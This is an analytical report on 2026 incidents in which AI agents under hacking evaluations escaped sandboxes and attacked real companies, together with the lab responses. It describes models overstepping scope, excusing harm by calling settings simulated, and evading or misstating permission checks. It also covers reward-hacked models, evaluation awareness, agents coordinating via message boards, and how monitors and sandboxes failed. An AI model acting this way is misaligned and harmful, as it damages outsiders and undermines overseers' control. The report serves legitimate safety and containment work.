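Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The model gets a capture-the-flag task and can capture the flag only by breaking into the package server and a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the break-ins easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill, and it left notes from other agents explaining what to do.

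| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task (150 runs) | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | – | – | 38% |

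In the hacking task, Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often as Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, whose rates were two percentage points apart, a difference well within chance. However, neither of those models did better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did severe harm only 22% of the time, even though it had attacked the same real company in four separate runs. Anthropic seems to have recovered from one unusually bad model rather than improved with every generation.

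The sandbox results look more like steady progress, since the models with the lowest rates are all recent. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in every scenario, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often than Mythos 5 did.

These results support the view that the models, and not only the tests, were at fault in the summer. Every model did severe harm in some runs of a hacking task with a stated scope, and all but Mythos 5.1 tried to leave the sandbox during ordinary technical work. But Anthropic lists ambiguous permission among the conditions that drew out the harm, so the limits may not always have been clear.

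The zeros for Hugging Face are limited evidence of safety, because Mythos 5 also scored zero despite having attacked real outsiders in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests. Anthropic also tested only its own models, so the results don't show how OpenAI's current ones would behave.

### Harm in a world the model calls fake

The percentages probably overstate how often these models would do harm elsewhere. In AISI's test on the real internet, Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 21% of runs, about a quarter of its rate in the simulation, even though AISI also counted milder actions. Anthropic's auditor was trying to provoke harm, and its task had no permitted solution.

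A more serious objection is that the models acted like someone playing a game, so the test measured how well they recognized a simulation. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while writing that both were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did harm only when they described the environment as a simulation, which it was.

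It helps to split the rate into two parts:

rate of harm = (share of runs in which the model decides the setting is fake) × (share of those runs in which it then does harm)

If a model decides that the setting is fake in 60% of runs and does harm in half of those, its overall rate is 30%, close to the rate for Opus 5. A more convincing simulation would lower the 60% if the model weighs evidence fairly, but not if its reasoning is biased toward excusing the harm, and we can't tell which is true from the 30% alone. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided the setting was fake less often than Mythos 5 did, and did harm less often once they had decided so. The second drop is more encouraging because it depends less on how convincing the simulation was.

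Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased here, as it had been on the real internet, but did not question the model as thoroughly as it had about the original run. It also acknowledges that the auditor may reveal that the scenario is a test, for instance when messages supposedly from humans read like AI writing.

The objection limits what the percentages mean, but it doesn't excuse the models. Mythos 5 made the same assumption on the real internet and was wrong. A model that can't reliably tell a test from real use does best to act as though the people are real, and Anthropic already asks this of Claude. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Claude's constitution, which calls it prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real".

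To measure biased reasoning more directly, Anthropic built 12 more scenarios and ran each model five times on each. An AI grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

The improvement is large, but Anthropic built the test from situations that had brought out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models. If Anthropic picked those situations because older models failed them, a newer model would tend to score better even if it hadn't improved. The biased-reasoning scores also don't match the results of the hacking task. Opus 4.6 was among the worst at biased reasoning, yet it did severe harm about a quarter as often as Mythos 5. Something besides biased reasoning must have contributed to Mythos 5's 82%, perhaps its greater skill at finding a harmful way to complete the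 task.

### Later models and the tests they recognise

Anthropic's broad audits before release have been a poor guide to this kind of behaviour. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 later did severe harm half as often in the hacking task. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (24 July 2026) found "no new concerning alignment properties". Its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) ranked that model slightly behind Opus 5 for overall conduct but ahead of Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 did the least harm of all in the hacking task.

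According to the same document, an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, so the true rate is above the 0% found in the sandbox scenarios. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, and one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the summer's incidents had made the company less certain.

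Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company found it less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. No model can score below Mythos 5.1's 0%, so Anthropic must have used a harder test or compared Mythos 5.2 with an older model. The contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), show that the Mythos 5.2 system card now has separate sections on impossible tasks, harmful packages and sandbox escapes. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, but complains that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes".

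The newer models may also be better at recognising tests. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model was internally treating its situation as a test, and an AI judge scored whether this had affected a real choice. According to cheema, the judge found such an effect in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about how recognition changed the models' behaviour, or by how much.

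At first sight, 43% is too low to explain away a good result. Suppose recognition suppressed all misbehaviour in those transcripts and none in the other 57%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the true rate would be

1 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.75

times the observed one, so a low rate would still be fairly low. But the two groups may be quite different. The situations that most tempt a model to break out may also look most like tests, and then recognition could hide nearly all the misbehaviour. The figures also come from Anthropic's general audit, and recognition may be more or less common in the sandbox scenarios.

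A model that believes it is being tested can do more harm or less. Mythos 5 took its surroundings for a hacking exercise with no real people in it, and did more. A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct will probably do less, which may be partly why Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays. OpenAI calls behaviour "reward-seeking" when it depends on what a model believes its grader rewards, and notes that training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of several leading models reason about this without special prompting. Such a model might break into a server to get a flag if it thinks the grader rewards that, but stay within its limits if it expects restraint to be rewarded.

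We also can't fully rely on what a model writes about its situation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

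### Exercises left out and cheats put in

The most useful evidence about training comes from comparing models that share most of their training history. Anthropic had left its exercises with impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's final training because it doubted their quality and worried that they made the model lazy. After the incidents, it resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a broader set of such exercises, and compared the resulting model with the released one.

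The checkpoint had averaged about 5.2 on the test of biased reasoning. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the version with more exercises averaged 2.8, so the score fell more than twice as far with more exercises. Anthropic also no longer thinks the exercises were particularly to blame for laziness.

This supports its view that leaving them out was a mistake, but the comparison measured how the model reasons, not how often it attacks anyone. Anthropic had also changed the released version's rewards to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask questions may be less inclined to check whether it has permission, though this is speculation.

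The habit of excusing bad behavior because a setting is simulated, which did no damage in training, may also have contributed. Models do much of their training on mock websites and applications. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which could no longer be solved as intended because of a fault. In one case, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox anyway.

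It was right about the sandbox. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. That fits what Mythos 5 did on the real internet, but the evidence is mixed. Within the affected groups of tasks, the habit fell from 0.65% to 0.14% as Mythos 5's training went on, so the rewards were probably not strengthening it. Late in its training, Opus 5 showed the habit slightly more often than Mythos 5, at 0.21%, yet it did far less harm in the hacking simulation.

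In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a model of the same class as Claude Opus behave worse by training it on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting "Hacker-Opus" broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies to get an answer key. The checkpoint they had started from never made an unauthorised attack.

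In a scenario modelled on AISI's test, the researchers told Hacker-Opus that its internet access was real and that nothing outside the test was in scope. It attacked outsiders even after describing their systems as real. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons, checked that the site appeared real, and attacked. The objection about simulated settings has less force here, because Hacker-Opus didn't need to call its victims fake. (The variant that scored 38% in Anthropic's table appears to come from this work.)

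This is good evidence that rewarding cheats in training can produce such attacks. OpenAI had found that the training behind its own incident rewarded cheating, but it had no comparison with training that didn't. Qi and colleagues still call reward hacking only a "plausible risk factor" in the summer's incidents. That seems right, because they chose environments in which a model could cheat, to imitate training by a developer that had made no serious effort to prevent cheating. Mythos 5 also never attacked in the Hugging Face simulation, so its fault was probably milder than Hacker-Opus's or somewhat different in kind.

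Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or gave it no way to earn a high score by misbehaving. The researchers found it very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything was wrong, so an ordinary audit could have passed the model even though it attacked outsiders in every one of their simulated incidents.

### The same model with a product's instructions

Anthropic compared different models, whereas OpenAI kept the task the same and changed the instructions and software around the model, which bears more directly on ordinary use. In a preliminary experiment on ExploitGym, OpenAI compared the short, general instructions it uses to test research models with the instructions and software that customers get. The customer setup could cut break-ins more than a hundredfold.

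If this holds up, a figure for a model's propensity is incomplete unless it comes with the instructions and software that the model had.

But we cannot work out the final rate from a hundredfold reduction without knowing the starting rate, and OpenAI gave neither. If one agent in five broke into something before, one in 500 still would afterwards. That would be 20 out of 10,000 agents, and in July a single agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others.

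OpenAI also wrote that the rate "can" drop this far, which sounds like the best case. It credits the production set-up of ChatGPT in one passage of its report and that of Codex, its programming tool, in another. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its limits in replays, most of the effect wore off within three turns. A product's standing instructions may work better than a single reminder, but a test of short tasks wouldn't show whether they do.

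The two companies' findings are compatible. Instructions can keep a model from acting on a bad tendency, while training determines how strong that tendency is. Anthropic's simulations also suggest that stating a scope doesn't always keep a model within it when the task can't otherwise be done.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model with its usual safeguards almost never attacks outsiders. It runs n independent tests and sees no attack. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

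(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a developer sees no failures in n test runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need roughly 4,700 runs to support the same claim.

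Most of the reassuring results so far fall well short of this. For the variant that attacked Hugging Face in 38% of simulated runs, Anthropic's chart shows an error bar from about 26% to 52%, which suggests roughly 50 runs. If Anthropic ran the production models equally often and saw no attacks, their true rate could still be up to 6%. If Mythos 5.1 had a clean record over 150 runs in the sandbox scenarios, its true rate there could be up to 2%. For UK AISI's 297 sabotage scenarios, the upper bound is about 1%.

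If each of the 3,000 runs lasts 20 hours, which is well within the range of the runs behind Anthropic's break-ins, they take 60,000 hours of computing time in total. A tester who wanted an answer in three days would have to keep more than 800 agents running at once. Short runs would take less computing time, but the worst behaviour in the summer mostly came late in long ones.

The runs also have to be independent. If 3,000 agents share a message board and none acts outside its limits, this may mainly show that none happened to make the discovery that would have led the others to do so.

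Even 3,000 independent runs support a claim only about conditions like those in the test. Imagine that every test task has a permitted solution, and that the model never misbehaves on such tasks. The developer concludes that the rate is below one in 1,000. In real work, a file is missing or a login has expired in, say, 1% of long tasks, and the model oversteps in 30% of those. The overall rate is then

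0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003,

or three in 1,000, three times the supposed upper limit. More runs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. The opposite error is just as easy to make. A figure like Mythos 5.1's 33% comes from a task chosen for its lack of a permitted solution, and most of what customers ask for is nothing like that. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment. Until someone measures that, nobody can convert the simulated rates into a forecast for ordinary use.

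Records of actual use avoid part of this problem because the tasks are real. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 while its own staff used it. The model's system card describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. All of this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions, and the workarounds were aimed at finishing the user's task.

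That is encouraging, and milder than anything in the hacking tests. But an agent may produce a thousand completions in a single long run. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of containing a workaround, the chance of at least one in the run would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 10%.

The true figure is probably lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and an agent that gets around one check is likely to do it again in the same run. But it could be higher, because Anthropic can count only the cases its monitors caught.

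## Changes to how tests are isolated and designed

Nobody knows how often models exceed their limits in ordinary work, and no developer has shown that training can remove the tendency. Since August, testers have therefore concentrated on limiting what an agent can reach when it does exceed its limits, and on fixing the faults that gave agents a reason to look outside the test. Their announcements often mix finished work with plans. For example, OpenAI's August report lists its reforms under "Changes made", but several items describe tools that OpenAI "is developing".

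### Why blocking the internet was not enough

In July, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could contact the package server, which had one. OpenAI calls such an indirect path "transitive".

To find these paths, a tester has to follow every chain of permitted connections that starts at the sandbox. If a sandbox can contact five shared services, and each of those can contact five more, then up to 30 services (5 + 25) are within two steps. A tester who checks only the sandbox's own connection misses all of them, and the sandbox is sealed only if none of them can reach the outside.

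A package server normally passes on only what it should, so an agent can't use that path unless it finds a flaw in the server. OpenAI's isolation had in effect depended on its agents not being good enough to find one.

Isolation can also fail through a permitted route that has no flaw. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Kimi K3 could look up the answers to its test because Frontier Security's list of sites approved for package maintenance left GitHub reachable.

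### Several barriers instead of one

OpenAI plans to keep high-risk tests from reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems. If a task needs online material, the agent may use only a service that supplies stored copies. The agent's code must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Two network barriers surround it, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster, and further controls should stop a hacked machine from changing its own network rules. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services.

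Two barriers help much more if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each fails in one test out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one test in 10,000. But if one test in 1,000 also has a fault that gets an agent past both barriers, the combined rate rises to about 0.0011, eleven times higher. The package server was a fault of this kind, because it gave agents a way round OpenAI's other network controls.

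By 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had strengthened its containment, moved work into offline environments and set its strongest models to attack the new defences. Those models still found ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses itself than to learn of them from another company's incident report, but the results also show how hard it is to judge a sandbox from its design.

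AISI had a different problem to fix, because it had allowed internet access on purpose. In August it promised that staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and that its cyber ranges would get the fine-grained network controls it already used elsewhere. It also decided that test designers should assume a capable model may try to act outside its limits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had made the promised changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluations. AISI called this the first phase and said more work remained.

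Anthropic's main problem was that it had trusted a partner's environment without checking it. On 31 August, it published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the interface through which the model receives and returns text, and the keys to that interface stay outside the sandbox. The partner must verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic has restarted external hacking tests on these terms and says it follows the practices itself.

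Checking once would not be enough, because settings change and people make mistakes. Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent tests and found no agent that had broken through a sandbox to outside systems, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used.

A correctly configured sandbox may still contain an unknown flaw, so partners should also let the model attack it before the test begins. The model studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

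Anthropic wants partners to run long trials in which a model tries to escape the test environment. Short trials can miss rare escapes. If each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999^100), while 5,000 runs will find it more than 99% of the time. The results also depend on the model trying its best to escape and reporting honestly when it succeeds.

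### Tasks with a solution and a stated limit

In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, many of the agents that acted outside their limits had tasks they could not finish. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that every task is "actually solvable in principle". AISI's new checks are stricter because they test whether the agent can solve the task by the intended route. The difference would have mattered in July, when the wrong prompt made some of AISI's agents think that a solvable range had no permitted solution.

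Anthropic's experience with training tasks suggests that faults are common even where people look for them. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Training environments differ from hacking tests, but a similar fault rate would mean that about ten in every 100 test tasks need repair.

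Another common fault was leaving limits out of the prompt. Under Anthropic's practices, every prompt should name the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It should also use orders such as "You should not access the internet" instead of statements about the environment. An order still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake.

Written limits are a weak barrier, though. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, warns testers in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

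Irregular's proposed changes are narrower. It plans to recheck the names of its fictional companies before each run. It also wants to agree on each exercise's setup with its customers in writing, which would address the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet.

Surprisingly, none of Anthropic's practices for partners, AISI's August commitments or OpenAI's plan of action includes a working way for a model to give up on a task, which the early Opus 4.6 lacked. This option is easy to build, and Anthropic's replays give it some of the best experimental support of any measure here. The closest published measure is Anthropic's instruction to stop and report, which covers only the trial escape.

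Contact between runs is hard to prevent. After OpenAI removed the shared login from its package server, the agents had a new message board within two days. They needed only a place where one run could leave something and another could find it. A sealed sandbox that the tester deletes after each run removes most such places, including public ones like the GitHub pages that AISI's agents used.

### The freight company task under the new rules

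The invented exercise from the opening section had a fictional freight company, a public web server and an internal database containing a flag. A tester applying all these measures might run it as follows.

The tester first checks that no real business or web domain uses the company's name. Domain endings reserved for examples can never belong to a real site, but they would tell the agent that the company is fictional. A short program then solves the task by the intended route. It signs in with the weak password, opens the backup file, takes the credentials and reads the flag. A colleague reads the prompt to check that it permits each step.

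The tester next builds a sandbox in which the agent's machine, the web server and the database share a private network used only for this run. The tester installs the tools the agent will probably need in advance, so the agent doesn't need a package server. The tester then tries to reach an outside address from all three machines, because in two of Anthropic's break-ins the agent got out through the target. After that, the model gets a supervised session in which its only task is to escape.

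The old prompt allowed the agent to target only the two company machines. The new one also forbids it from using the internet, contacting or deceiving anybody, or touching any other system, even one it finds within reach. If the target disappears or the task seems impossible, the agent should run a stop command and give its reason.

The agent wastes its forty steps on the login page, as before, but this time the database crashes at step 300. Unlike Anthropic's research model, which also lost its target, the freight agent can run a stop command. If it searches instead of stopping, it finds only the web server.

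Once the agent stops, the tester's program tries the intended route again. The program fails too, so the tester discards the run and starts another with new machines and passwords. If the program had succeeded, the run would have counted as an ordinary failure.

These checks also make the measurement more accurate. Suppose an agent finds the flag in six of ten runs, and the database crashes in two of the other four. Its score is 60% if all ten runs count. Excluding the two broken runs makes it six out of eight, or 75%, which is a better estimate of what the model can do.

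### What is in place

Most of what testers have announced falls somewhere between a promise and a finished change:

| Measure | Fault it answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, with a check before every evaluation | Open connection in Irregular's environments | Anthropic applies it to partners and itself |
| Justification for internet access; fine-grained controls | Open internet in AISI's ranges | AISI reported it done in October |
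| Independent barriers and virtual machines | Route through OpenAI's package server | Under way in August; OpenAI reported stronger containment in October |
| Trial escape by the model | Unknown flaws in a sandbox | In Anthropic's practices; OpenAI has run its own version and plans to make it continuous |
| Check that the task has a solution | Impossible tasks, missing targets, wrong prompts | In Anthropic's practices; part of the redesign that AISI reported done |
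| Scope written as instructions | Prompts with no rule about outsiders | In Anthropic's practices |
| Fresh check of fictional names | Attacks on a company with a matching name | Planned by Irregular |
| Command for stopping without penalty | Opus 4.6's failed attempts to quit | Tried in Anthropic's replays; missing from the published practices |
| Separation of runs | Message boards | OpenAI removed the shared login in July; its later attack exercise still found gaps |

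Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told The Record that Irregular's list of improvements had no dates, no named owners and no criteria for checking them, and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Anthropic's practices are easier to assess because they are specific, but readers still can't see whether a partner follows them.

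### Realism against containment

Testers disagree most about whether test environments should have internet access. Irregular calls controlled access "at times critical" for realism. Cyber security experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) think the most capable models may need test environments with no outside connection, because OpenAI's agents got past ordinary network restrictions. By late August, AI labs and security firms were reconsidering internet access more widely, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

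AISI and Anthropic have settled between these positions. AISI wants to constrain the agents while keeping the realism its tests need. Anthropic's default is no access, but it will consider exceptions for unreleased models if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

How much an offline test underestimates a model depends on what the model would have used the internet for. Testers can copy manuals and common tools into the sandbox beforehand, but they can't provide a tool nobody expected the agent to need, or a real person who might fall for a trick. If a model's ability depends on such things, its score will be too low, and its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

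Internet access can also make a score too high. Before the summer's incidents, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, searched its old transcripts and found models looking up walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag tasks. Companies don't publish walkthroughs for breaking into their networks, so a model that finds one for a test has shown little about how it would do against a real company's network. This weakens Irregular's argument when it is applied to tests built on public exercises, but less so for original scenarios like Irregular's own.

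Offline testing therefore seems the right default, because testers can replace much of what the internet provides to an agent, and an online test that goes wrong harms people who never agreed to take part. An exception is easiest to justify when the ability being tested can't exist offline, such as running an attack from rented servers. Even then, testers could simulate the servers first and see how much the simulation leaves out.

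### What explicit rules can hide

A prompt that forbids attacks on outsiders protects them, but testers then learn less about how the model behaves without that rule, which most users will never think to write. AISI learned how Mythos 5 treats outsiders partly because the test prompt neither allowed nor forbade attacks on them.

Testers can study a model's ability and its conduct separately. Every test of ability can state the limits, while simulations compare the model's conduct with and without them. If a model oversteps in 2% of simulated runs with stated limits and 30% without them, the second figure is the better guide to what might happen when a user forgets to set limits. A model may recognise the simulation, which is one reason some researchers value evidence from realistic tests. That is a reason to build better simulations, but it doesn't justify leaving the limits out of a test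 in which the model can reach real people.

Rules can also lower a score. An agent may avoid a permitted route that looks risky if its limits are strict, or quit a task it could have solved if it is allowed to stop at any time. With the freight task, the tester can count how often the agent gave up while the intended route still worked. If that happens often, the score reflects the model's tendency to give up as well as its skill.

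### The price in time

Irregular usually has two to three days for a round of tests, and a long trial escape and a fresh check of every task would take up much of that time. Testers can save time by preparing the tasks before the model arrives, but they need the model to run the trial escape.

Checking tasks takes especially long when they come from real software. If an expert needed eight hours for each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the whole set would take about 7,200 hours, or more than three and a half years of full-time work. Some tasks would still be unresolved after eight hours, because failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

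Removing every task without a known solution would make the set safer, but it would also remove the hardest problems, the ones that could reveal a new level of ability. Designers can avoid this tradeoff by planting the weakness themselves, as in the freight exercise, so that they know a solution exists. However, planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. If testers keep an unsolved task, a working exit and a sealed network become more important.

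The pauses also delayed testing and research. AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking tests in late July and was not ready to resume most evaluations until around the start of October, about nine weeks later. New models, including Mythos 5.1, kept arriving in the meantime. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. The incident was part of the reason, but OpenAI also had early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research".

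Strict requirements may leave fewer outside organisations able to test the most capable models, because small testing firms can't reassign engineers to meet them the way large developers can. In the spring, for example, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

### Guidance for other testers

Shared guidance could reduce that burden, but little has appeared. The Australian publication of 12 November is the most direct example. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use credentials and networks, or in which testers have reduced the safeguards, and is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. It recommends that they work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and access, and that they rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly and that testers can cancel, which might have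 helped at OpenAI, where one agent used key material that others had left behind.

As a longer-term plan, AISI offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, to work with the companies on practices that could later inform formal standards. It says it is not trying to impose requirements on them. The US center's advice concerns cheating and predates the incidents. Between September and early November, METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a study of OpenAI's monitoring, and testimony to the US Senate, but no guide to isolating tests.

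On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, handles their requests for internet access and sets conditions for stopping a test. It also said it would bring together national institutes, other labs and independent evaluators within weeks. Irregular promised a white paper on internet access, with OpenAI's participation, but gave no publication date. For now, Anthropic's practices are probably the most binding, because a partner that ignores them risks losing early access to Anthropic's models.

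## Watching tests while they run

Anthropic's practices for partners also require a live monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. Anthropic wants the monitor to alert a person and end the exercise if the run leaves that scope. Neither OpenAI nor AISI had similar monitoring on the tests that went wrong in July, and Anthropic had watched only some of its high-risk tests live.

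### Before, during or after the damage

General security alerts come from tools that watch an organisation's whole network for signs of a break-in, such as odd logins. They aren't designed to follow a test. AISI learned of the attack on myNetwork through an alert about Tor traffic, which it acknowledges came after the attack. These tools mainly protect the organisation that runs them, not the outsiders an agent might attack.

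A live monitor checks an agent's actions during the test. It can be a fixed rule, such as a ban on contacting any address outside a list, or another AI model that evaluates each step. A monitor that checks actions before the computer carries them out can prevent the first harmful one. If the monitor only alerts someone, the agent keeps working until that person responds.

Reviewing transcripts afterwards can prevent a repeat of what an agent did, though it can't undo it. A prompt reading of Opus 4.6's January transcript might have prevented a repeat. Testers also need these reviews to find out whom to notify. Reviews can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to investigate roughly 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents, or about $300 per transcript, though some of the credits went to experiments.

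Opus 4.7's attack on the real company shows how much timing matters. The model started downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the company, and deleted an account about 70 actions after that. The run had 2,074 actions and lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so at an even pace the model took 61 to 207 actions an hour. At that pace, it would have started the download 7 to 25 minutes after finding the company and deleted the account 28 to 93 minutes after finding it. If a monitor had paged someone as soon as the model found the company, and that person had taken half an hour to decide what to do, the model would already have downloaded the email addresses, but the person might still have been able to save the account.

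### What Anthropic's monitors would have caught

For its September assessment, Anthropic tested four kinds of monitor on its first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New halting monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode (share of actions denied) | 66% | 55% | 7% |
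| Review afterwards | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |

Anthropic built the halting monitors after the incidents. They look for an agent that aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. When they find one, they block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic reports that the monitors catch this behaviour reliably, but doesn't give a rate.

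The cyber classifiers' perfect score is less useful than it looks. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the prompt described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. A single flag can end a session, so a tester who left these classifiers on would get almost no results. The test does suggest that a customer would find it very hard to carry out such an attack with a released model.

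Auto mode belongs to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. A classifier checks each proposed action that the user's rules don't already allow. If it denies the action, the agent learns why and can try something else, and after three denials in a row the user has to decide. If each action had the same independent chance p of denial, the average number of actions before three denials in a row would be

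(1 − p³) ÷ ((1 − p) × p³).

That gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5 and 11 for Opus 4.7, but more than 3,000 for the research model, which is longer than either of the other two runs. Denials probably come in clusters, so the user would likely hear sooner. But a hacking test may run overnight with no user there to answer.

Anthropic also ran a few replays to see what the models did after a denial. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to reconnaissance. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and got blocked again. The research model rarely continued its attack after a denial, but auto mode would have denied few of its actions. Anthropic thinks this may be because the run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. A monitor without information about which machines are in scope is unlikely to distinguish a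 permitted attack from a forbidden one.

The monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's own account of its situation. Anthropic is making this monitor more robust to biased reasoning. In the meantime, it is running another monitor on its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

A monitor needs to read a model's chain of thought to learn what the model is trying to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring only actions and outputs worked far less well than monitoring the chain of thought. The monitor should still check any claim about the outside world against other evidence.

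### Tests with the benefit of hindsight

OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has an "auto-review" model that checks actions needing elevated permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments with runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but that may not have been early enough to protect anyone else. The agents had been on the internet since 8 July. They took over the application on Modal on the morning of 9 July, almost two days before they first extracted Hugging Face's production keys early on 11 July. A page 30 hours before the breach, for example, would have been too late for the Modal customer.

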